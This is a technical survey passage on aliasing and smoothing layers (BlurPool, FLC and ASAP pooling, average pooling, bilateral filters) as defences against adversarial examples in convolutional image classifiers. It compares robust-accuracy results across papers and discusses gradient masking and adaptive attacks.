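Keeping every second value can turn an alternating pattern into a constant, an effect called aliasing. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 looks like an even grey of 0.5 from a distance, but the layer keeps only the 0.6s, or only the 0.4s if it starts one pixel later. Aliasing can also change slower waves. If a wave repeats every three pixels with values 1, −0.5, −0.5, sampling every second pixel gives the same three values, but they now span six pixels of the original.

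*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), which uses anti-aliased layers in medical image classifiers, gives the general formula. If a layer keeps every d-th value in each direction, the spectrum V of the feature map becomes

V↓(ω₁, ω₂) = (1/d²) · Σ V(ω₁ − 2πk/d, ω₂ − 2πl/d),

where k and l each run over d values. The term with k = l = 0 is the original spectrum, and the other terms are shifted copies that land on top of it. The copies do no harm only if the map contains nothing at frequencies above π/d, which for a stride of 2 means no wave that repeats more often than every four values.

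*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, by Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, shows how an attacker could use this. Its toy system is the difference filter [1, −1] with a stride of 2, which detects vertical edges. On a flat grey image, the filter outputs zero. The attacker adds +ε and −ε to the pixels in a checkerboard pattern. At every position the layer keeps, the filter subtracts −ε from +ε, so the whole output rises to 2ε. With a stride of 1, the output would alternate between 2ε and −2ε, and later averaging would cancel it.

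The attacker can also use the checkerboard to draw a picture in the edge map. Multiplying the checkerboard by a picture of a dog, for example, raises the output by 2ε where the picture is bright and leaves it unchanged where the picture is dark, so a faint dog appears. A person looking at the attacked image sees little, because neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions. The layer skips every second row, so the attacker can use those rows to hide the change.

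This demonstration shows only that such attacks are possible. The filter is fixed and the attacker needs no gradients, whereas a real network has many learned filters. The demonstration also uses ε = 16/255, twice the usual perturbation limit in tests. The way to test whether aliasing explains a large part of real networks' weakness is to remove the aliasing and attack the modified network.

### Filtering before the sampling step

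Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, studied small image shifts rather than adversarial attacks. Moving an image by one pixel can change a classifier's answer, and he traced this to downsampling. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is the same as taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. His method, BlurPool, blurs the maxima before discarding any.

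Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row moves by one position, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ before sampling changes the two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other. For a strided convolution, BlurPool runs the convolution at stride 1, applies ReLU, blurs and then samples. On ImageNet, the blurs raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although Zhang had expected that discarding information might lower it.

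A short blur leaves some aliasing, however. The weights ¼, ½, ¼ still pass a quarter of the wave that repeats every three values. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, remove the fast waves completely by working on the spectrum itself. FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling halves the size of a feature map in four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each channel.
2. Rearrange the coefficients so that the slowest waves are in the centre.
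3. Keep the central half in each direction and discard the rest. For a 32×32 map, this keeps 256 of 1,024 coefficients.
4. Transform the smaller grid back into an ordinary feature map.

The method has no parameters to learn or tune. It is the extreme case of overlapping pooling windows, because every output value depends on the whole input map.

Because the filter cuts off sharply in frequency, it has ripples in space, so faint copies of every strong edge appear beside it. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, found such ripples after repeated FLC pooling and proposed a successor, ASAP (aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling). Before the cut, ASAP multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth curve with weight 1 at the lowest frequency and smaller weights at higher frequencies. This reduces the ripples but weakens some frequencies that the smaller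 map could have represented.

### Aliasing from ReLU and max pooling

Downsampling is one source of aliasing, and ReLU is another. ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, and corners contain high frequencies. If the feature map is too coarse to represent these frequencies, they appear as false lower ones, even at stride 1.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba estimate how much the function can raise the highest frequency in a signal by approximating ReLU with a polynomial of degree 4. The polynomial matches ReLU with a mean squared error below 1% on normally distributed inputs, and it can raise the highest frequency by a factor of at most 4. Their anti-aliased ReLU therefore enlarges the map by a factor of 2, blurs it by another factor of 2, applies ReLU, blurs again and returns the map to its original size.

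They found that blurring alone did not give enough robustness, so they also changed the ReLU. A ReLU that discards most of a channel can alter the signal drastically, so their version first shifts the channel upwards until at least 60% of its values are positive. For example, the 40% quantile of −5, −3, −1, 2 and 4 is −1.8. Adding 1.8 and applying ReLU gives 0, 0, 0.8, 3.8 and 5.8, so three values stay positive instead of two. A channel that already has enough positive values is not shifted.

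The defence blurs both before and after max pooling. BlurPool blurs only afterwards, which is too late to remove an alternating change, because max pooling has already turned it into a uniform brightening.

### Results without adversarial training

Removing aliasing did little to make an ordinarily trained network robust, which suggests that aliasing is not the main cause of adversarial examples. Grabinski and colleagues replaced the usual downsampling with FLC pooling in a Preact-ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 7.15% to 10.00% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and from 6.68% to 11.27% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They call these changes marginal and conclude that correct downsampling needs to be combined with adversarial training.

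ASAP did no better on ImageNet. This table shows results for a ResNet-50 attacked at 1/255 with the one-step FGSM and with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. The last column gives accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as noise, blur and fog.

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | APGD | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 75.85% | 36.00% | 0.07% | 40.80% |
| FLC | 77.13% | 59.05% | 0.53% | 50.51% |
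| ASAP | 77.12% | 57.72% | 0.67% | 50.76% |

Anti-aliasing raises accuracy under FGSM by more than 20 points, but under APGD the network still misclassifies more than 99% of images at an eighth of the perturbation budget usual on CIFAR-10. The highest accuracy under APGD for any of the five architectures was 1.32%. The gain on damaged images is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the standard networks used pretrained weights while the anti-aliased ones were trained for the experiment, one per architecture.

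On CIFAR-10, with five training runs per network, ASAP was 2 to 3 points more accurate under APGD than standard downsampling for three architectures and slightly less accurate for the fourth. All the networks kept between 66% and 78% accuracy. A standard Preact-ResNet-18 kept 69%, compared with 7% under PGD in the FLC experiments, so the APGD attack was probably much weaker, although the training also differed.

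Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba got the most favourable results. They changed the ReLUs and the pooling as well as the strides, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD in ℓ∞.

| Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| one blur at the input | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% |
| all five blocks anti-aliased | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
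| adversarial training | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% |

Anti-aliasing adds 50 points of accuracy at 2/255, far more than FLC pooling achieved at half that budget, but little of this gain remains at 8/255. It also lowers clean accuracy by 6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell further, from 66.61% to 48.53%, while accuracy at 2/255 rose from 4.04% to 21.83%. Anti-aliasing usually added 10 to 30% to the training time, while adversarial training added 200 to 300%.

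From these results they conclude that aliasing plays a significant role in the weakness of ordinary networks. The results are consistent with that claim, but they don't isolate the effect of smoothing. On the ResNet-50, blurring alone did much worse than blurring combined with the shifted ReLU. The shift is not a blur, and it keeps more units active, which could change robustness for reasons unrelated to aliasing. The evaluation is also less thorough than for most defences in this field, since it used FGSM and PGD but not AutoAttack.

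For comparison, the 1-Lipschitz BRONet keeps 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about 6 points lower, but it also has a robustness certificate.

### Average pooling instead of strides

A simpler change is to replace each strided convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by average pooling. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) includes a theorem about this change in untrained networks, where all the weights are random.

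Those weights are usually chosen to have a typical size of 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the unit, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. In a network with d input values, the slope of a score with respect to each input is then about 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every input by ε in its worst direction, so the score changes by about d · ε/√d = ε√d, which grows with the size of the image. Adding strides to the convolutions doesn't change this, because their weights follow the same rule.

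Average pooling is an exception to the rule. Its weights are fixed at 1/*a* for a window of *a* values, smaller than the 1/√*a* that random weights would have. The theorem shows that each average-pooling layer divides the slopes by √*a*, so a 2×2 window halves them. Five such layers reduce a 32×32 map to a single value and divide the slopes by 32, which exactly cancels their growth with image size.

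Simon-Gabriel and colleagues go too far in writing that this would make the network completely robust, because the slopes would stop growing with image size but would not be zero. The proof also requires windows that don't overlap. It assumes that the weights leading out of any one unit are uncorrelated, and with overlap a unit would feed several windows through the same fixed weight. The theorem does not cover the effects of later training.

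The researchers trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three downsampling methods: average pooling, strides and max pooling. Each network had a 2×2 pooling step after every second convolution. Clean accuracies were very close, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. But they were more vulnerable than the theorem predicted, and their slopes were about ten times as steep after training as before. The strided networks showed no such discrepancy. The researchers leave the reason open, but a likely one is that average pooling shrinks the useful signal along with the attack, so training enlarges the weights to recover it.

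### Random noise and the last pooling layer

Much of the recent evidence for smoothing concerns random noise. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) compared 1,174 pretrained image models on pictures with added Gaussian noise. They then ran controlled tests, training ResNet-50 networks on five smaller datasets with different pooling near the input. Replacing max pooling with average pooling raised accuracy on noisy test images for all five datasets, with gains ranging from 0.7 points on photographs of birds to 15.8 points on photographs of aircraft.

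Averaging shrinks the noise, whereas taking the maximum of a noisy window tends to pick values that the noise has raised, so the result is too high on average. With a suitable blur before sampling, the noise energy per output value falls with the square of the sampling factor.

None of this carries over directly to an attacker, who would choose a pattern that survives the averaging. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which presents a method for cleaning images before classification, measured adversarial changes to 512 ImageNet pictures and found that repeated average pooling makes the distribution of their values look more and more Gaussian. This doesn't show that pooling makes the changes harmless, because the distribution ignores where in the picture the values are, and a broad, harmful pattern can have the same distribution as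 harmless noise.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, start from noise too, but they test their conclusions with attacks. They study the last pooling layer, which reduces each channel to one number before the classifier. Suppose noise changes each of the H×W values in a channel independently, with mean zero, by an amount between a and b. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that the channel's mean moves by γ or more is at most

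2 · exp(−2HWγ² / (b − a)²).

If the changes lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the bound is 0.27 for a 4×4 map and 0.0007 for an 8×8 map. Averaging over a larger map should therefore give a steadier result. For max pooling, the bound gets worse as the map grows, because a larger map is more likely to contain an extreme value.

Xu and colleagues admit that the independence assumption rarely holds in a real network, and an attacker would violate it on purpose, so the experiments matter more. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and enlarged the final feature map by removing strides from earlier layers. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

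| Final map | Clean, average | Clean, max | PGD, average | PGD, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.53% | 79.36% | 49.05% | 47.30% |
| 4×4 (standard) | 82.56% | 81.49% | 53.50% | 53.29% |
| 8×8 | 84.13% | 81.12% | 55.37% | 52.87% |
| 16×16 | 82.65% | 78.59% | 54.96% | 50.17% |

Max pooling does as well as average pooling on the standard map but worse on larger ones, as the noise argument predicts. Average pooling works best with an 8×8 map. Under AutoAttack, going from 4×4 to 8×8 also raised robust accuracy, from 49.71% to 51.24% with TRADES and from 52.76% to 54.14% with DAJAT, a more recent training method. Clean accuracy rose with both.

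These are gains of one to two points on top of adversarial training, and smoothing may not explain all of them. The experiment also reduces the number of strides, so the network does more computation on finer maps, which increases what it can learn. The network also has one fewer sampling step at which aliasing can occur.

### Single-step adversarial training and its sudden failure

Smoothing makes the biggest difference in single-step adversarial training, which uses FGSM to avoid the much longer training time of the standard multi-step PGD. At first, robustness to both attacks rises. Then, in what is called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to zero, often within a few training iterations, while accuracy under FGSM jumps.

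The cause is that FGSM works poorly on curved loss surfaces. If the surface becomes strongly curved during training, FGSM's single step produces inputs that don't fool the network. Training then includes no successful attacks, so it no longer pushes the network to stay robust.

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) deliberately triggered the failure by adding to each CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern that identified its class. With a pattern about as strong as the attack, single-step training collapsed at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which it was stable on the original images. The pattern was easy to learn but too weak to resist the attack on its own, so a robust network had to combine it with other features. This made the loss surface more curved in both single-step and multi-step training. Multi-step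 training then brought the curvature under control, but single-step training did not, and its final curvature was about 100 times as high. After the collapse, the network relied on the pattern and ignored the rest of the image.

After a collapse, the FGSM changes also move to high frequencies, and Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing in the downsampling layers rises at the same time. They reasoned that a network without aliasing might not collapse, and tested this by training Preact-ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and several kinds of downsampling. One of these, wavelet pooling, keeps only the coarse part of a wavelet transform. Early stopping ends training when accuracy under a stronger attack begins to drop.

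| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| standard, early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| BlurPool | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FLC | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

The standard network is almost as accurate under FGSM as on clean images, but it has no robustness to the stronger attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. FLC pooling has the lowest accuracy under FGSM and by far the highest under the stronger attacks. Its accuracy is similar under PGD and AutoAttack, so its robustness doesn't depend on PGD being a poor attack. A wider network gave 38.37% with FLC pooling, 28.54% with early stopping and 0.00% with BlurPool.

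The same pooling layer added 3 points at 1/255 in ordinary training and almost 37 points at 8/255 in adversarial training. Smoothing is therefore better seen as an aid to adversarial training than as a defence. The robustness comes from training on attacks, and smoothing keeps the training attack effective. AutoAttack made fine-grained changes to images when attacking the collapsed network, but changed their broad structure when attacking the FLC network. An attacker who can no longer use fine patterns turns to coarse ones, and only adversarial training prepares the network for those.

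The size of the benefit depends on whether the standard network collapses. No network collapsed on CIFAR-100, where FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.13% to 15.40%. The ASAP experiments used a different training schedule and three runs per network, and the standard Preact-ResNet-18 did not collapse on CIFAR-10 either. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 32.52%, compared with 33.15% with FLC pooling and 33.20% with ASAP. For a Wide-ResNet-50-2, FLC pooling averaged 29.69% with a standard deviation of 11.81 points, so at least one run must have done much worse than the others. ASAP reached 37.62% and varied by only 0.24 points.

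Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the single-step experiment with FLC pooling and got 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, which confirms the original finding, but 0.0% at 16/255. They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images instead of changing the network. This gave 47.0% at 8/255, close to the 50.6% that multi-step training achieved on the original images, and again 0.0% at 16/255, where multi-step training still reached 29.2%. High frequencies and aliasing can therefore contribute to the collapse, but they are not its only cause.

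Single-step training saves a lot of time when it stays stable. On one V100 GPU, a pass through CIFAR-10 took 27.3 seconds with plain FGSM training, 34.5 with FLC pooling and 115.4 with multi-step PGD training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and single-step training had 63.52% clean accuracy and 27.29% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 55.62% and 26.24% for an earlier single-step method. The best multi-step network in the comparison had similar clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy.

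The case for smoothing is weaker in multi-step training, which doesn't need protection from collapse. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba anti-aliased the first two blocks of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 fell from 42.08% to 39.50%. The same change helped against ℓ2 attacks, which the training had not included. At the largest ℓ2 budget they tried, accuracy rose from 22.28% to 38.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.29% to 47.10% on Tiny-ImageNet.

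## Do smoothing layers hold up against attacks designed for them?

A smoothing layer can look strong under one attack and fail under another. On ImageNet, for example, anti-aliased downsampling did well against FGSM but failed against APGD. The tests that count use adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Tests that ignore the defence often overstate its robustness because of gradient masking. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. For example, rounding pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Random noise inside a network changes the gradient every time the attacker computes it. Very large scores can also mask gradients. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient had rounded to zero for this reason.

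Gradient masking can be recognised by several signs. A multi-step attack can do everything a single-step attack can, so if a network is more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, the gradients are probably unreliable. Accuracy should also keep falling as the perturbation budget grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack that uses gradients should also do more damage than a gradient-free one such as Square Attack, which has less information. A defence can show none of these signs and still be weak, because a better attack may exist.

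Two papers made such checks routine. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step without a useful gradient, they ran that step normally but replaced it with a simple approximation when computing gradients, a technique called BPDA. Where a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation, or EoT. One of the broken defences relied partly on smoothing, since it cleaned images before classification with methods including JPEG compression and a reconstruction that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

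Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although many of the original papers had already included attacks described as adaptive. None of the thirteen was a pooling or blurring layer.

### Why a blur doesn't stop an attacker who knows about it

A blur with fixed weights is a linear operation, so it has an exact gradient. To attack a network that starts with a blur, the attacker computes the gradient at the blurred image and backpropagates it through the blur. For a symmetric blur, this amounts to blurring the gradient. PGD does this automatically if the blur is part of the network under attack.

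Suppose a classifier blurs a long row of pixels with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ and then computes a score with the weights 1.3, −0.7, 1.3, −0.7 and so on. An attacker who doesn't know about the blur raises and lowers alternate pixels by ε. Without the blur, this would change the score by an average of ε per pixel. The blur removes alternating patterns, so the score doesn't change and the classifier looks invulnerable. An attacker who knows about the blur finds that the gradient through it is 0.3 at every pixel and raises every pixel by ε, which changes the score by 0.3ε per pixel. The blur has therefore reduced the classifier's sensitivity only by a factor of about three.

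Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, give the general version of this argument. To get a change *a* out of a smooth filter, an attacker must put in approximately J⁻¹*a*, where J is the matrix of the filter's slopes at that image. If the filter reduces a pattern to a quarter of its height, the attacker must make that pattern four times as large. If the filter removes the pattern completely, the attacker cannot use it. But the attacker doesn't need to enlarge a broad pattern that the filter passes at full strength, and a network is usually vulnerable to some broad patterns.

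Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* that adaptive attacks can directly neutralise Gaussian filters, the standard bell-shaped blur. They report no experiment on this, but it follows from the argument above. Their own defence blurs the image with a different filter, then restores the detail with an image-generating model. On ImageNet, the filter replaces each pixel with the average of the other pixels in a 3×5 window around it. With this blur alone, a ResNet-50 kept 55.85% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The ResNet-50s with anti-aliased downsampling kept less than 1% at 1/255.

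The difference probably comes from how the defences were tested. Dai and colleagues deliberately wrote the blur so that no gradient passes through it, and their white-box attacks compute gradients only for the image-generating model. An attacker who knows the blur's fifteen weights can write a version that passes gradients and gives identical output. An average is no harder to neutralise than a Gaussian, since both are fixed convolutions. The two performed about equally well in the full defence, with 67.61% robust accuracy for the 3×5 average and 66.89% for a 3×3 Gaussian.

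Dai and colleagues also report a result that helps explain why a blur works so well when the attacker hasn't planned for it. When they rounded adversarial examples from AutoAttack to the whole brightness levels that an image file can store, about 38% no longer fooled the network. Attacks tend to produce images just past the decision boundary, so almost any unexpected change can push them back. The researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attack can easily overcome rounding.

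### A large first layer with max pooling

*First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, AAAI 2025) claims that changing only a network's first layer can improve its native robustness, meaning the robustness that comes from architecture and ordinary training, without adversarial training. The new layer is called an adversarial noise filter. In ResNet20, a small 20-layer network, it replaces 16 filters of size 3×3 with 256 filters of size 15×15 and adds max pooling over 5×5 windows at stride 1. The first convolution grows from 432 weights to 172,800, in a network that originally had about 270,000 in total.

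The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, with 40 steps for PGD. Other researchers produced the last three networks in the table.

| ResNet20 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.26% | 42.86% | 27.03% | 12.41% |
| with the new first layer | 83.09% | 59.56% | 59.98% | 55.14% |
| penalty on high-frequency filters | 90.54% | 53.12% | 44.42% | 29.14% |
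| FLC pooling | 91.52% | 52.49% | 30.25% | 8.48% |
| adversarial training | 70.31% | 49.93% | 46.34% | 36.47% |

The new layer raises accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 43 points and lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. The network with this layer is 26 points ahead of the best other network without adversarial training, and Suresh and colleagues report that it also significantly outperforms the adversarially trained one.

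PGD leaves slightly higher accuracy than FGSM in five of the seven networks that Suresh and colleagues tested with the new layer, and in none of the ordinary ones, which is a warning sign. But the difference is never more than 1.3 points, and it could be harmless. Within so small a budget, the loss may rise almost linearly. The most damaging change would then move every pixel value by the full 1/255, which FGSM does exactly and PGD's small steps may not quite reach.

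*First line of defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2024), the longer preprint of the same paper, reports these results for the new layer, and those at larger budgets settle the question. Its figures at 1/255 differ slightly from those above.

| ℓ∞ budget | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, ordinary ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.00% | 60.23% | 55.23% | 11.40% |
| 2/255 | 40.18% | 36.79% | 27.12% | 0.06% |
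| 4/255 | 21.83% | 11.02% | 2.97% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 12.35% | 0.85% | 0.00% | – |

From 2/255 upwards, PGD is the stronger attack, and accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows, as it should. At budgets up to 4/255, AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowers accuracy 5 to 10 points further than PGD. The robustness at 1/255 therefore seems real, and gradient masking explains little of it, but it disappears at the budgets most of the field uses. At 8/255, this network has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

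A change of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, and results at this budget also depend heavily on the network and its training. In Liang and Huang's experiments, a VGG-11 with no defence kept 60.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 and essentially none at 4/255. Suresh and colleagues' VGG16 reached 60.42% at 1/255 with the new layer and 43.83% without it. At 2/255, the 1-Lipschitz BRONet was two and a half times as accurate under attack as the ResNet20 with the new layer, and its clean accuracy was only 2 points lower.

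The comparison with adversarial training is misleading for two reasons. First, the adversarially trained network was trained on attacks at 8/255, so it lost clean accuracy in order to resist changes eight times as large as those in the test. Second, it was weak for an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy at 1/255 was 36.47%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues must keep at least 44%, because any network's accuracy at 1/255 is at least as high as its accuracy at 8/255. The weaker network was trained with FGSM, a single-step method prone to sudden collapse, though its small size may also have held it back.

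#### Does the layer work by smoothing?

Suresh and colleagues describe their layer as a denoiser, but they have weaker evidence for this than for its robustness. They tested every combination of its three components under PGD at 1/255.

| Large filters | More filters | Max pooling | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 91.26% | 27.22% |
| no | yes | no | 91.16% | 29.91% |
| no | no | yes | 88.35% | 45.37% |
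| yes | no | no | 85.68% | 45.54% |
| yes | yes | no | 86.64% | 40.12% |
| no | yes | yes | 89.72% | 49.92% |
| yes | no | yes | 80.99% | 51.71% |
| yes | yes | yes | 83.09% | 59.93% |

Max pooling and large filters each add 18 points on their own. Neither necessarily blurs its input, because the network learns the large filters and can make them sharp, while max pooling can turn an alternating pattern into an even brightening. Max pooling with more filters may be the best compromise, since it gains almost 23 points under PGD and loses only 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

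The overlap between pooling windows doesn't seem to be what helps. With a 5×5 window at stride 1, each value can belong to 25 windows, so the pooling layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 5. At stride 2 the constant is 3, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 55.23% to 56.56% at 1/255 and from 27.12% to 29.06% at 2/255. With a 2×2 window at stride 1, accuracy at 1/255 was 55.1%, about the same as with the 5×5 window, and clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher. The constant of 5 would make any ℓ2 certificate for this network five times weaker, but it doesn't measure how well the network resists the ℓ∞ attacks in these tests.

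Suresh and colleagues measured denoising by comparing the size of the attacker's change after the first residual block with the peak brightness of the input image. By this measure, the full layer reduced the change to about a quarter of its size in the ordinary network. But a layer can shrink the change merely by shrinking all its outputs, including the signal, so a fair measure would compare the change with the size of the features. They also plotted the loss and found a smoother surface with the new layer, but the plots show how the loss varies with the network's weights, and an attacker changes the image instead.

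The results with random noise don't fit the denoising explanation well either. In ResNet20, the new layer raised accuracy on images with strong Gaussian noise from 73.32% to 78.43%. In VGG16, it lowered accuracy on such images from 75.06% to 67.14%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 17 percentage points.

Suresh and colleagues ran PGD at 4/255 against the ordinary network and the network with the new layer, then plotted the frequencies of the resulting changes. The changes were strongest at high frequencies for the ordinary network, but concentrated at very low frequencies for the network with the new layer. PGD had found the broad patterns that the layer lets through, even though it wasn't designed to attack this layer, and it left the network with 11% accuracy.

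#### Larger images and fixed filters

On ImageNet, the new layer gave no useful robustness on its own, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with single-step adversarial training at 4/255. Their ResNet-50 then kept 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, while a comparison network kept 24.32%. That network was a weak baseline too, since an earlier single-step method achieves 26.24% even at 4/255. Without the new layer, their ResNet-50 kept 1.05% under AutoAttack but 26.17% under PGD. The conference version of the paper labels this network as adversarially trained. If so, its training had probably collapsed, and the layer may have helped by preventing this, as FLC pooling can.

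Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, also found robustness without adversarial training only at a small perturbation budget. They split each convolution into filters that combine neighbouring positions within a channel and weights that combine channels, then trained only the channel weights and left the filters at their random starting values. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, these networks were more robust than fully trained ones, and smoothing the random filters increased their robustness further. With adversarial training, the advantage of the fixed filters disappeared.

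### Filtering feature maps and averaging channels

In *BlurNet* (2019), Raju and Lipasti placed a layer of standard blur kernels after a network's first convolution to defend against black and white stickers that make classifiers misread stop signs. The stickers introduce high frequencies into the first feature maps, which the blur is meant to remove. They tested this fixed blur with a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the images on a different network and so cannot adapt to the blur. For white-box attacks, they instead trained the network to produce smooth feature maps. The best version penalised differences between neighbouring values and reduced an adaptive attack's success rate from 90% to 20%. Stickers make large changes to a small area, so this figure isn't comparable with robust accuracy under a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.

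*Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* (Bashivan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) averages over channels instead of positions. It arranges a layer's channels in a square grid, for instance 16×16 for 256 channels. Each channel's output becomes the mean over a 3×3 block of neighbouring channels at the same position in the image. The blocks overlap, so a channel typically contributes to nine of them.

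Averaging the outputs of nine filters is the same as applying one filter whose weights are the average of the nine. After a convolution, this pooling therefore computes nothing that an ordinary convolution couldn't, but it changes what the network learns. Neighbouring channels receive similar gradients during training, so the filters being averaged learn to detect nearly the same feature. Bashivan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the images and inside the network during training, and they switched it off for the tests so that it couldn't mask gradients.

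The attacks on ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 used an ℓ2 budget of 1, about seven times the usual certified radius of 36/255. The noise levels in the table are standard deviations.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise 0.1 | 88.44% | 9.51% | 34.64% | 7.05% |
| noise 0.1, kernel average pooling | 80.00% | 63.07% | 20.10% | 19.44% |
| noise 0.2, kernel average pooling | 72.21% | 59.90% | 32.24% | 31.28% |
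| TRADES (adversarial training) | 81.79% | 52.29% | 63.93% | 49.64% |

Kernel average pooling is almost 11 points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD but 30 points less accurate under AutoAttack. This is a clear case of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, lowers accuracy to 20.10%, while 100 steps of PGD with full access to the network leave it at 63.07%. In the adversarially trained network, PGD does more damage than Square Attack, as is normal.

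Even 19.44% may be too high. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack broke hardly any images that Square Attack hadn't already broken, so an attack that got around the gradient masking could lower the figure further. Bashivan and colleagues write that the pooling significantly improves robustness against all the attacks, but under Square Attack it lowered the accuracy of the network with noise 0.1 from 34.64% to 20.10%. The method's main advantage is its speed, since a pass through the training data took 14.5 seconds, compared with about 101 for adversarial training.

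They also added random noise to adversarial examples for 1,000 images before classifying them, which raised accuracy from 21.70% to 67.30%. An attacker who knew about the noise would have searched for examples that survive it, for instance by averaging gradients over many noisy copies. The gain therefore measures how fragile the examples were, much like Dai and colleagues' result with rounding.

### Noise with edge-preserving filters

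Stalder and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image, with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, then apply a bilateral filter many times. They keep both steps on during the attack. A bilateral filter is a local average that gives neighbouring pixels less weight the further away they are and the more their brightness differs, so it smooths flat areas and keeps strong edges.

They theorise that the two steps fail against different attacks. A filter pushes a changed image back towards the original but fails if there are adversarial examples very close to the original. Noise moves the image in a random direction, which defeats attacks that rely on a narrow region of adversarial examples but not a wide one. To beat both steps, an attacker needs a wide region of adversarial examples close to the original.

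The test used EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. EoTPGD is a version of PGD that averages the gradient over several random draws of the noise.

| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | FGSM | APGD | EoTPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| filters only | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| noise only | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
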